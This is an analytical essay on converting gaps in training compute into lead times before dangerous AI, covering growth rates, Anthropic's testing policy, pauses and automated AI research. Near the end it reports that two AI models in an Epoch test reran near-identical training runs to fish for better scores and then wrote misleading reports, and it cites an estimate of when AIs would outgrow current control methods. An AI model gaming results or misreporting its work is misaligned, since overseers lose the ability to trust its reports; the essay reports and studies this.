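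Heim and Koessler accept much of this, and recommend compute only as a first filter, not as the sole basis for deciding which safeguards a model needs. They point out in its favour that only companies that can afford the extra scrutiny use large amounts of compute. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer has to do an unnecessary assessment, which is tolerable.

Hooker's objection is strongest when a dangerous model falls below the threshold and nobody examines it. GPT-5, for example, is more capable than GPT-4.5 but was trained with less compute. Heim and Koessler's answer works best if regulators keep adjusting the threshold and can examine models below it, as the EU's rules allow.

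An error of half an order of magnitude would put a few models on the wrong side of a legal compute threshold, and a regulator could correct the mistake. But if a warning and the danger it signals are two orders of magnitude of compute apart, the same error is a quarter of the distance between them.

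## Converting a compute gap into years

To turn a compute gap into a lead time, we need to know how fast developers will cross it. Suppose training compute grows by the same factor r every year, and let g = log₁₀ r, which is the growth in OOMs per year. After T years compute has grown by g × T OOMs, so crossing a gap of D OOMs takes

T = D / g

If g changes over time, the growth has to add up to the gap:

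∫₀ᵀ g(t) dt = D

For example, suppose g starts at 0.7 and falls steadily by 0.1 a year. After T years, developers have crossed 0.7T − 0.05T² OOMs. They close a gap of two OOMs in four years, but growth stops after seven years at a total of 2.45 OOMs, so they never close a gap of three. If growth is slowing, two people who disagree about D by half an OOM may be disagreeing about whether developers ever reach the danger point.

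### The parts of the growth rate

The compute in a training run depends on how much money the developer has in chips, how much computation each dollar buys, what share of the chips the run gets and how long it lasts. These factors multiply, so their growth rates in OOMs add:

g = g_money + g_per-dollar + g_share + g_length

For a gap in effective compute, we also add g_software, the rate at which methods improve.

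Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows 5x a year, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Computation per dollar has grown 1.49x a year since 2023, and Epoch AI finds that training runs have lengthened by about 1.4x a year. Dividing 5 by both leaves 2.4x a year for the first and third factors together, which is approximate because the estimates cover different periods.

| Part | Growth per year | OOMs per year |
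|---|---|---|
| Money in chips and the share of them given to one run | 2.4x | 0.38 |
| Computation per dollar | 1.49x | 0.17 |
| Length of the run | 1.4x | 0.15 |
| Training compute | 5x | 0.70 |

Epoch AI also reports that training costs grow 3.5x a year. That agrees with the table, because the cost of a run already reflects its length, and 2.4 × 1.4 is about 3.4. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.4 would count the longer runs twice.

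Training runs can't keep getting longer, because a developer who wants to finish by a certain date has to choose between starting early with older chips and methods and starting later with better ones. If chips and methods together improve by a factor of e^k a year, a run of L years ending on that date gets effective compute proportional to L × e^(−kL), which is highest when L = 1/k. Epoch AI uses improvement rates of 1.35x a year for hardware and 3x a year for algorithms. That makes k = ln(4.05) ≈ 1.40, so the best length is about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

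Epoch AI expects leading developers to reach this limit on run length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The date depends heavily on how fast software improves. If methods improve 10x a year, the same formula gives a limit of 4.6 months, which the trend in run length would have passed in mid-2025.

Once training runs stop getting longer, compute growth falls from 5x a year to 3.6x, and one order of magnitude takes 1.8 years instead of 1.4. The slowdown could be larger, because this estimate attributes 1.4x a year to longer runs, which is only a fifth of 5x growth on a log scale, while Epoch AI attributes about a third of all scaling since 2018 to them. But developers could compensate by building clusters faster or spreading a run over several sites.

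A company can also increase a training run's compute by giving it a larger share of the chips the company already has. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. One calculation in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that training gets a tenth of a company's research compute. If so, a company in a hurry could increase a run's compute by up to 10x (one OOM) by giving it all of its research compute. A 10x increase equals 17 months of growth at 5x a year. The company could do this only once, and it would have to stop most of the experiments that improve its methods.

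Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause doesn't by itself change any of these parts, because g depends on what developers train.

### How long one order of magnitude takes

The next table shows how many years it takes to cross one OOM. The first column of results counts only training compute. The other two count effective compute, assuming that methods improve 3x a year in one column and 10x a year in the other.

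| Growth of training compute | Compute only | With 3x software | With 10x software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x a year | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 2.5x a year | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 2x a year | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 1.4x a year | 6.8 | 1.6 | 0.9 |

The top row is the trend since 2020. The second is roughly what developers could sustain if their largest runs grew only as fast as chip sales. The bottom row is roughly what better chips alone would provide if budgets and run lengths stayed fixed.

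Without software progress, closing the gap takes almost five times as long in the slowest row as in the fastest, but only about 50% longer if software improves 10x a year. So someone who believes the high estimates of software progress has less reason to expect a chip shortage to cause a long delay, at least if methods keep improving at the same rate when compute growth slows.

If training compute keeps growing 5x a year for two years and then slows to 2x a year, a three-OOM gap will take 7.3 years to close. The first two years cover 2 × 0.70 = 1.40 OOMs, and the remaining 1.60 take 1.60 / 0.30 = 5.3 years. If growth stayed at 5x a year, the whole gap would take 4.3 years.

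If the three OOMs are effective compute and software adds a steady 3x a year, the slowdown matters much less. Developers cross the gap in 2.8 years, compared with 2.6 without the slowdown. If software adds 10x a year, they cross it in 1.8 years, before the slowdown starts.

### Why training runs can outgrow the chip supply for a time

A drop from 5x to about 2x is plausible because the world's supply of AI chips grows much more slowly than the largest training runs. These are Epoch AI's latest figures.

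| What grows | Growth per year | Years per OOM | Period | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest training runs | 5x | 1.4 | since 2020 | November 2026 |
| OpenAI's total compute | 4x | 1.7 | 2023 to 2025 | May 2026 |
| Capacity of the largest data centre | 3.3x | 1.9 | since August 2024 | June 2026 |
| Total AI computing capacity | 2.6x | 2.4 | latest year | November 2026 |
| Computing power of chips sold per quarter | 2.5x | 2.5 | since 2024 | November 2026 |

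The figure for training runs is least certain for recent years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes in a footnote that there is little data on closed models after early 2025.

Growth in supply has already slowed. The computing power of newly sold chips was growing about 6x a year in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. An estimate from early 2026 says the total stock has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022, while Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives 2.6x for the latest year. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the stock eventually grows at the same rate, so we should expect the stock's growth to be close to 2.5x a year.

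The largest training run can grow faster than the world's stock of chips as long as it uses a small part of that stock. If the run grows 5x a year and the stock grows 2.5x, the run's share doubles every year. That could continue for several years if the share starts at 1%, but for only one year if it starts at 50%.

In the running example, the warning comes at 10²⁷ FLOP and danger at 10²⁹. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 16 million Nvidia H100s were operating at the end of 2025. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 30% of peak speed, all of these chips together would have needed eight months to perform 10²⁹ FLOP. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. If its owner used it for nothing else, it could already perform about 10²⁸ FLOP in nine months, which is halfway from the warning to danger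 on a log scale.

The limit for a company comes sooner than the limit for the world, because no company has all the chips. Epoch AI thinks the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs of Google and Meta) probably had less than half of the operating total at the end of 2025. It estimates that OpenAI had 10% to 15%, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20%. It calls these estimates more tentative than its usual work.

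The time before a company's share rises from s₀ to some maximum s is

t = log₁₀(s / s₀) / (g_company − g_world)

In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute, and their compute grows 4x a year while the world's grows 3x. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. With the later figure of 2.6x for the world, their share reaches 80% in 3.2 years, or early 2029 counting from the end of 2025.

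Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x, according to Epoch AI's figures from November 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. Some of this growth takes compute from other companies. For example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. The hourly price of renting an AI chip also rose about 30% from the start of 2026 to May, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that has to outbid others for chips gets less compute for each extra dollar than the trend in chip prices implies.

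### Money, power and chip production to 2030

Once the leading companies use most of the world's chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the total supply. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. Each dollar also buys 1.49 times as much compute each year, so the compute they buy grows 2.5x a year, which matches the growth in chip sales.

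Growth of 4x a year would require spending to rise by 4 / 1.49 = 2.7x annually. If spending were $1 trillion in 2027, it would have to reach about $19 trillion in 2030, nearly a fifth of current annual world output. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI starts to speed up the economy dramatically. Even the current pace strains the companies paying for it. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* listed a projection that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

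Power is a less immediate limit. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers more than 500 systems built since 2019 and finds that the performance of the leading ones doubled every nine months. Each year they had about 1.6x as many chips as the year before, and each chip was 1.6x as fast. Their power use and hardware cost doubled every year. Epoch AI calculates that if these trends continue, the largest system in 2030 will need 9 gigawatts and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Today's largest sites need close to one gigawatt.

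Since August 2024, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled even faster, every seven months. Meta's Hyperion site should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, about 2.5 times Colossus 2's current capacity. Data centres of this size take around two years to build, so companies have already started much of the construction that will determine training compute in 2028. Forecasts for the next two years are therefore more reliable than forecasts for 2030.

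An earlier edition of Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identified memory and advanced packaging (the step that joins processors and memory into one unit) as the bottlenecks in making AI chips in 2025.

None of this would make growth stop suddenly. Suppose spending on chips went flat after a year in which the total stock had grown 2.6x. Each year, new chips would still provide 1.49x as much computation per dollar as the year before. Ignoring chips that wear out, the stock would grow 1.9x in the first flat year, 1.7x in the second and 1.6x in the third. The drop to 2x in the three-OOM example is close to what flat spending would produce at first. If spending stayed flat, the last OOM would take longer than in the example.

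A path like this is only one possibility. Bengio and colleagues think AI progress could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically through 2030.

### How a compute slowdown could affect abilities

The examples so far assume that software progress continues at the same rate when compute growth slows. Whitfill and colleagues argue that software progress would slow too, because researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better methods.

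They measure ability by METR's time horizon. An AI agent's 50% time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best agents doubled every seven months. The model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and E is the compute used for experiments. A is the multiplier from better methods, so A × C is effective compute. The constants β and λ are positive. A positive β means that good ideas get harder to find. If E stayed fixed, A would keep rising, but by a smaller percentage each year. To keep A growing at a steady rate, a company has to keep increasing E, and in the long run

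growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

Suppose that training and experimental compute both grow at rate x, and that Y is proportional to effective compute raised to a power γ. Then

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × x

Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the time horizon, because training runs and methods both improve more slowly.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45, and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. On these estimates, ten times as much training compute alone makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long. Ten times as much of both kinds of compute makes it 7.7 times as long, once research has caught up.

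We can apply the same idea to the three-OOM gap in effective compute. If software improves 3x a year while compute grows 5x a year, software would improve only 1.6x a year after compute growth drops to 2x. The gap would then take 3.3 years to close, compared with 2.8 years if software kept improving 3x a year.

#### The test on Llama and Qwen

If the model is right, plotting time horizon against training compute on a log-log chart should give a straight line for AI models built with the same methods, and the lines for different methods should have the same slope. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, which each include several sizes. They estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. They ran METR's own tasks only on the Llama models, and less carefully than METR usually does.

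With a single slope for all 30 data points, training compute explained 91% of the variation within the groups. The trend flattened for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text and the largest had too little text for its size. When the team used Hoffmann's formula to correct for this, the figure rose to 95%.

The fit covers about four orders of magnitude but only two model families. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider it decisive, and they note that other theories would also predict a straight line. The fit supports the link from training compute to time horizon, but it doesn't test the claim that methods improve in proportion to experimental compute, which is why a compute slowdown causes such long delays in their model.

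#### From 2029 to 2033

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its own compute spending, which the press reported in 2025. In those projections, compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. If the past trend continued, AI would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2029. With the slowdown, it would reach that level in 2033, and 80% reliability on such tasks would come seven years later than on the past trend. The team describes the scenario as mainly illustrative.

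Milestones that would have come later slip more because developers spend more of the journey at the slower rate. If growth drops from g₁ to g₂ at time t_s, a milestone that would have arrived at time T after t_s is delayed by

(T − t_s) × (g₁/g₂ − 1)

When growth drops from 5x to 2x a year, g₁/g₂ is 2.3, so each year between the slowdown and the originally projected date delays that date by 1.3 years. The table shows the results for gaps of different sizes, assuming growth slows after two years.

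| Compute gap | Years on trend | Years with slowdown | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 2 OOMs | 2.9 | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| 3 OOMs | 4.3 | 7.3 | 3.0 |
| 4 OOMs | 5.7 | 10.6 | 4.9 |

A slowdown in compute growth adds the most time to forecasts that already put dangerous AI far away, and adds none to forecasts that put it one order of magnitude of compute away.

The delays would be longer if the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed the line to curve, the delay for week-long tasks was seven years instead of two.

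#### What the model leaves out

In the main model, research progress depends only on experimental compute, so more or better researchers make no difference. The model therefore excludes a software-only acceleration, in which AI systems do the research and improve methods ever faster without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and say their forecast holds only until such an acceleration begins, if it ever does.

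They also tried adding human researchers. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6x a year, halving compute growth lowered time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. That result is reassuring only if research labour keeps growing at about that pace. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents had been doubling roughly every month. Spending is a poor measure of useful research, but if research labour grew at even a small fraction of that rate, 1.6x a year would be too low.

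Data from 2026 can't yet test the forecast slowdown, which OpenAI's projections place around 2028. They can test whether ability grows in proportion to compute, and the evidence for that is mixed at best so far. Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. For models without reasoning, the rate is 6 points a year. Compute growth did not speed up by a similar factor. OpenAI's compute, for example, grew about 4x in both 2024 and 2025.

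A new way of using compute thus seems to have changed the rate of progress, whereas the model assumes that this rate depends only on how fast compute grows. However, the index doesn't measure time horizons, and reasoning may have been a one-off improvement. Direct measurements of time horizons would be better evidence, but METR's tasks have become too easy to put an upper bound on the time horizon of a model like Claude Mythos 5.

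### Anthropic's fourfold testing rule

Until February 2026, Anthropic used effective compute to decide when to repeat its full safety tests. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required full testing if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one tested. That meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic measured these improvements in months because it had no way to express them as compute.

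The policy measured effective compute by performance on relevant tasks, and Anthropic called the best way to do this an open research question.

A factor of four is 0.60 OOMs, so the time between tests is 0.60 / g years. In months, that comes to:

| Growth of training compute | No software progress | With 3x software | With 10x software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x a year | 10.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 |
| 2.5x a year | 18.2 | 8.3 | 5.2 |
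| 1.4x a year | 49.4 | 11.6 | 6.3 |

The six-month condition applies first unless effective compute grows more than 16x a year, since growing 4x every six months is 16x a year. If compute grows 5x a year and software improves 3x, effective compute grows 15x, and the two conditions are met at almost the same time. Anthropic aimed to finish testing within about a month of reaching the threshold. At 15x a year, effective compute would grow another 25% in that month.

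The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) required tests at least every three months. In October 2024, after one round had finished three days late, Anthropic extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* criticised the new wording as weaker, because Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether a full test was due.

The first version also included a "scaling buffer" of 6x compute (0.78 OOMs), meant to leave room before a model reached a dangerous ability. Anthropic later disclosed that the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that it had relied on rough predictions and could not predict one with confidence using its techniques. The gaps that forecasters discuss are much wider, at two to four OOMs.

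The main sections of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer contain the fourfold rule. This version took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current in December. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, a schedule introduced in the February 2026 rewrite, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

A calendar schedule gives fewer checks per OOM when progress speeds up. The policy's example of normal progress is 9x growth in effective compute a year, from 3x more compute and 3x better algorithms, and its figure for twice that rate is 81x. At 9x, a gap of two OOMs takes 25 months, enough for four to eight Risk Reports. At 81x, it takes under 13 months, enough for two to four. The old fourfold rule would have required three full rounds of tests within the gap at either speed.

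Anthropic must also publish an analysis outside the schedule when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. These extra analyses could keep pace with faster progress, but they depend on Anthropic's judgement of what counts as significant, whereas the old rule was based on a number.

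## When a fixed gap is crossed faster than the trend

Dividing a gap by a growth rate gives the right lead time only if compute grows smoothly, developers keep training larger models, and the pace of research doesn't change. If any of these conditions fails, developers may cross the gap much faster than the trend implies.

### Models arrive in steps

The 5x-a-year trend averages over separate training runs. Suppose a developer makes each run ten times larger than the last and releases a new model every 17 months, which matches the trend. If model A took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about as much as Grok 4, the table shows the next two models and where they would fall relative to a half-OOM gap in two possible positions.

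| Model | Month | Training compute (FLOP) | Warning at 10²⁷, danger at 3.2 × 10²⁷ | Warning at 3.2 × 10²⁷, danger at 10²⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 × 10²⁶ | before the warning | before the warning |
| B | 17 | 5 × 10²⁷ | past both points | past the warning only |
| C | 34 | 5 × 10²⁸ | past both points | past both points |

Dividing the gap by the trend gives a lead time of 8.6 months in both cases. When the gap is lower on the scale, the actual lead time is zero, because the first model to show the warning is already past the danger point. When the gap is higher on the scale, the actual lead time is 17 months.

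If each run is s OOMs larger than the last and we don't know where the gap lies, the chance that a gap of D OOMs contains a model is D/s, up to 100%. For a gap of half an OOM, the chance is 83% if runs grow fourfold each time, 50% if they grow tenfold, and 25% if they grow a hundredfold, as they roughly did between the early GPT models. The step size doesn't change the average lead time. With tenfold steps, half the cases give 17 months and half give none, so the average is 8.6 months.

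New models also use newer methods. If methods improve 3x a year, they add another factor of 4.8 between one model and the next, so each model has 1.7 OOMs more effective compute than the last. A half-OOM gap in effective compute would then contain a model only 30% of the time.

Steps after GPT-4 were often smaller than this, but a company might be able to take a tenfold step at any time by putting all of its research compute into a single run.

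A developer can reduce the risk by training an extra model between A and B. One run of 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about a third of B's compute, would ensure that no half-OOM gap between the two models goes untested.

Testing saved copies of B during training takes less compute but is less reliable. If the run lasts 200 days at a constant speed, it passes 10²⁷ FLOP on day 40 and 3.2 × 10²⁷ on day 126, which gives 86 days between the two points to notice a problem. But a large model early in its training is usually less capable than a smaller one that has finished training with the same compute. The saved copies also haven't been through reinforcement learning, so testing them would miss any problem that starts at that stage.

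### Hardware accumulates during a pause

If developers stop training larger models after a warning, chip factories can keep making chips. Developers could then have more hardware when training resumes than when it stopped, and could cross the same gap faster. People call this unused capacity a compute overhang.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the effect for two countries that agree to pause. Capability grows according to

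dF/dt = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

F is capability, on a scale from 0, where AI automates machine learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. K is installed compute, and x is the share of it that goes to capability research. φ(F) is how much AI at level F helps with research, and it rises tenfold as F goes from 0 to 1. The exponent ε, called the research elasticity, is one half, so four times as much compute makes research twice as fast.

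Installed compute doubles every six months, even during the pause. After two years there is 16 times as much, and research at any given level of capability can go four times as fast.

One country starts six months behind the other. It advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. The learning closes 10.6% of the remaining capability gap each month. The table shows how long the follower, if it secretly broke the agreement, would take to reach the level at which the leader stopped.

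| Months into the pause | Speed of the follower's own research | Time to catch up (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1x | 12.00 |
| 6 | 1.4x | 10.25 |
| 12 | 2x | 8.61 |
| 18 | 2.8x | 7.10 |
| 24 | 4x | 5.74 |

The capability gap is the same in every row, yet the time to cross it falls by more than half. An inspection system that takes ten months to detect cheating would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

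These figures describe a calibrated scenario. The follower's six-month lag and initial 12-month catch-up time come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the rate at which the follower learns from the leader to match those two values. Compute growth and the research elasticity are assumptions.

The result depends heavily on how the follower makes progress. At first, 81% of its progress comes from learning from the leader, which doesn't get faster with more chips. If the follower relied entirely on its own research and still began six months behind, its catch-up time would fall from 6.0 months to 1.7 over the two years. Doubling the time that AI takes to go from 0 to 1 at full speed only changes the catch-up time after two years from 5.74 months to 5.80.

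Compute growth also matters a lot. If installed compute doubled every nine months instead of every six, the follower that relies on its own research would need 2.5 months instead of 1.7 after a two-year pause. Chip sales have been doubling about every nine months.

Gan also gives a formula that we can use for a single developer. If a gap would take G years to cross at full speed without a pause, then after a pause of P years it takes

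log₂(1 + (2^G − 1) / 2^P) years

A one-year gap takes 3.9 months to cross after a two-year pause. The developer reaches the danger point after 27.9 months instead of 12, so the 24-month pause delays it by 15.9 months. In this formula, any pause delays the danger point, but by less than the length of the pause.

#### Do pauses make things worse?

In 2023, an open letter asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Critics of a pause argued that it would create an overhang, because chips and ideas would pile up and progress would then jump. In the example above, researchers would get only 3.9 months, instead of 12, to study the increasingly capable models between the warning and the danger. The developer could also make its first new run 16 times larger than its last, a step of 1.2 OOMs that might skip the gap entirely.

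Supporters of a pause can answer that it still delays the danger and gives researchers time to make AI safer. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 27% if they pause for a year and continue safety research, and 7% if they pause for two. Those figures assume that once one country reaches the end of the scale, the other's AI is no longer a danger. Without that assumption, a two-year pause only lowers the chance from 99% to 79%.

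The two sides also disagree about whether chips would pile up during a pause. Companies buy chips partly because they expect to train better models, so a long pause could reduce investment. But they also need chips to serve customers with existing models, and a ban on larger training runs wouldn't remove that demand. Gan's model can't be used to settle this, because its compute grows at a fixed rate whatever developers do. A pause that also limited chip production would leave a smaller overhang.

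### AI speeds up AI research

The third possibility is that AI does much of the research that improves AI. Methods could then improve far faster than they have so far, even without extra hardware.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimates how fast AI software would improve once a company could remove all but five or ten of its human researchers and barely slow down. If the company then went as fast as it could, his median estimate is that better software would add about 6 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute in the first year. He equates this to five years of progress at the recent rate of about 1.2 OOMs a year. Developers would cross a two-OOM gap in 20 months at the recent rate and in four months at 6 OOMs a year. If they reached this level of automation halfway across the gap, the first half would take ten months and the second half two.

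Greenblatt expects that after the full 6 OOMs, a company relying on today's kinds of control methods probably couldn't control its AIs. If the AIs were only four standard deviations above the best humans, and the company strictly limited their speed and number, he thinks they "might just barely be controllable". The AIs start slightly below the best humans, so at his rate of 1.2 standard deviations per OOM, they would reach that level after about 4 OOMs. That would take around eight months at 6 OOMs a year, or more than three years at the recent rate. He calls the analysis speculative.

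#### The AI 2027 method

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) used a different method for AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI development. They first estimated how long a fixed number of people with fixed hardware would need to get from one milestone to the next, then divided that time by how much AI would speed up the work.

| Step | Research time with people only | Speedup from AI, start to end of step | Forecast time |
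|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5x to 25x | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25x to 250x | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence at every cognitive task | 95 years | 250x to 2,000x | 0.16 years |

These estimates are medians, and the first applies only if the coder isn't already a superhuman researcher. The forecast gives a 15% chance that it is. The speedup grows during each step. The 4 years of work in the first step would take 0.8 years at a constant 5x speedup and 0.16 years at a constant 25x, and the simulation gives 0.3 years.

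They expected more than a century of human research to take about a year, but their 80% interval runs from three months to more than 70 years. Gan reports that their newer model's published forecasts for a similar stretch have medians of 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years.

The interval is wide partly because the research times are sensitive to the assumptions behind them. To get 19 years, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that people would have done 10 years' worth of research by the time AI matched a company's median researcher, and would need 5 more for it to match the best. That multiplies total research by 1.5. They defined the next step as twice as large, so it multiplies the total by 1.5², from 15 years' worth to about 34, which takes another 19 years. If matching the best researcher took 10 years instead of 5, the same calculation would give 60 years.

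The speedups also rest on judgement. For the superhuman researcher, they listed the ways it could save time and multiplied the gains from each, which gave a speedup of 417x. They thought this was too high and chose 25x, close to the results of two methods that used small surveys of AI researchers.

A year of progress in their forecast means a year of work by a fixed staff with fixed hardware, which produces less and less as good ideas get harder to find. In Greenblatt's, it means a year of progress at the recent pace, with growing budgets and more researchers. Their forecast fits over a century of progress into one year and his fits five years, but because the underlying years differ, this doesn't show that theirs is more than 20 times faster.

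Kokotajlo and Lifland also assume that training compute doesn't grow, so plain training compute could stay flat while AI goes from superhuman coder to superintelligence. An analyst who had put the danger point two OOMs of training compute away would see no progress towards it.

### Does progress accelerate or fade?

Faster research doesn't guarantee that progress keeps accelerating, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. The outcome depends on the returns to research effort. Let S be all the research done so far and A the efficiency of the resulting methods, and suppose that

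A ∝ S^m

Each doubling of research then multiplies efficiency by 2^m. If m is 1, efficiency doubles, and if m is 2, it quadruples.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. If efficiency doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers, so the speed of research is proportional to A. The next doubling of S requires twice as much work as the last, but the workforce works 2^m times as fast, so the doubling takes 2^(1−m) times as long. Progress accelerates if m is above 1 and slows down if m is below 1.

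The table shows how much this matters for a gap of two OOMs in efficiency, if the first doubling of research takes six months.

| Returns, m | Time for each doubling of research, compared with the last | Time to cross two OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41x | 120 years |
| 0.8 | 1.15x | 7.3 years |
| 1 | 1x | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87x | 2.1 years |
| 2 | 0.5x | 11 months |

The AI 2027 forecast accelerates for the same reason. Each step takes about five times as much human research as the one before, but the research speedup at the start of each step grows at least as fast, from 5x to 25x to 250x. If the speedup only tripled each time, to 15x and then 45x, dividing the human research time by the starting speedup would give 0.8, 1.3 and 2.1 years, so each step would take longer than the last.

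Anson Ho of Epoch AI reports that published estimates of the returns, m, are very uncertain and range from below 1 to above it. Many assume that software has improved 3x a year, but he thinks the figure is closer to 10x. If the same research produced 10x, m would be 2.1 times higher, because log(10)/log(3) ≈ 2.1. That would raise an estimate of 0.6, at which progress fades, to about 1.3, at which it accelerates.

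But he also thinks these estimates overstate how much research contributed. Some algorithms help more in larger training runs, so part of the measured improvement came from buying more compute. Correcting for that would lower m, but nobody knows by how much.

### The compute bottleneck

If progress in methods depends on larger training runs, a company with fixed hardware can't repeat the past rate of progress just by adding AI researchers, because it also needs compute to test ideas. Ho gives the example of reasoning training, which would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. Researchers limited to small experiments might have tried the idea and dropped it.

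Kokotajlo and Lifland lower their forecast speedup to account for scarce compute. If researchers worked 30 times faster with the same chips, they would have one-thirtieth as much compute for each hour of their own working time. Based on informal polls, they guessed that this would cut the progress made in each of those hours to 22% of normal, making research about 7 times faster overall instead of 30. They expect tireless AI coders to recover some of the loss by catching bugs before an experiment starts, stopping failed runs early, and designing smaller tests.

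There are other ways around the bottleneck. Ho accepts that AI researchers might find many improvements that work at any scale, or a few that help enormously without more compute. Better data and reinforcement learning tasks might also depend less on scale than new network designs do. But he doubts such improvements are easy to find, because people would probably have found them already. One reply is that millions of AI researchers, each better than the best human, might find improvements that people couldn't.

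Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, consider the cost of experiments and the months it takes to train a model from scratch. They conclude that both have possible workarounds, and that the evidence on returns is compatible with runaway progress.

One way to deal with slow training is to make runs shorter, which also makes the steps between models smaller. At 6 OOMs a year, a company that trains a new model every three months takes steps of 1.5 OOMs, so a half-OOM gap would contain a model only a third of the time. With monthly runs, the steps would shrink to half an OOM, small enough for such a gap to contain a model, but researchers would have only a month to study each model before the next arrived.

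Ho leans towards expecting strong compute bottlenecks. He gives about a 15% chance to 5 OOMs of software progress in a year, while Greenblatt's median is more than 5 OOMs. The two forecasters therefore disagree widely about how fast a two-OOM gap could close after automation, though neither has ruled out the other's view.

### How much of the research can AI do now?

In October 2026, Epoch AI published a direct test of whether AI can invent a new training method, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours, without internet access, to find a post-training method that beat a strong existing one. For comparison, Epoch used a recent human-invented method that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

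Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after adjusting for how much it slowed training, or 35% on a more generous reading. Fable 5 achieved 2%, according to Owen's full report (2026). Sol's small improvement seems to have come from copying methods it had already learned.

The human method was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but neither matched its results, so carrying out a good idea was also difficult for them. The test covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye expect any recent model to do much better than models did a year ago.

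AI already does other parts of the work. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol post-trained Luna from a fairly vague prompt. It also reports Anthropic's statement that, between major changes of approach, people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of the work. Yet OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places Sol below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, and Anthropic said in June that no AI could yet design its own successor without human help.

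These results suggest that the extreme speedups in the forecasts have not begun, although smaller ones may have. They also suggest that the forecasts may underrate how much the need to check AI models' work could slow research. Both models in Epoch's test repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and then wrote misleading reports. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If people have to check every result an AI researcher reports, adding more copies of it won't speed up research nearly as much.
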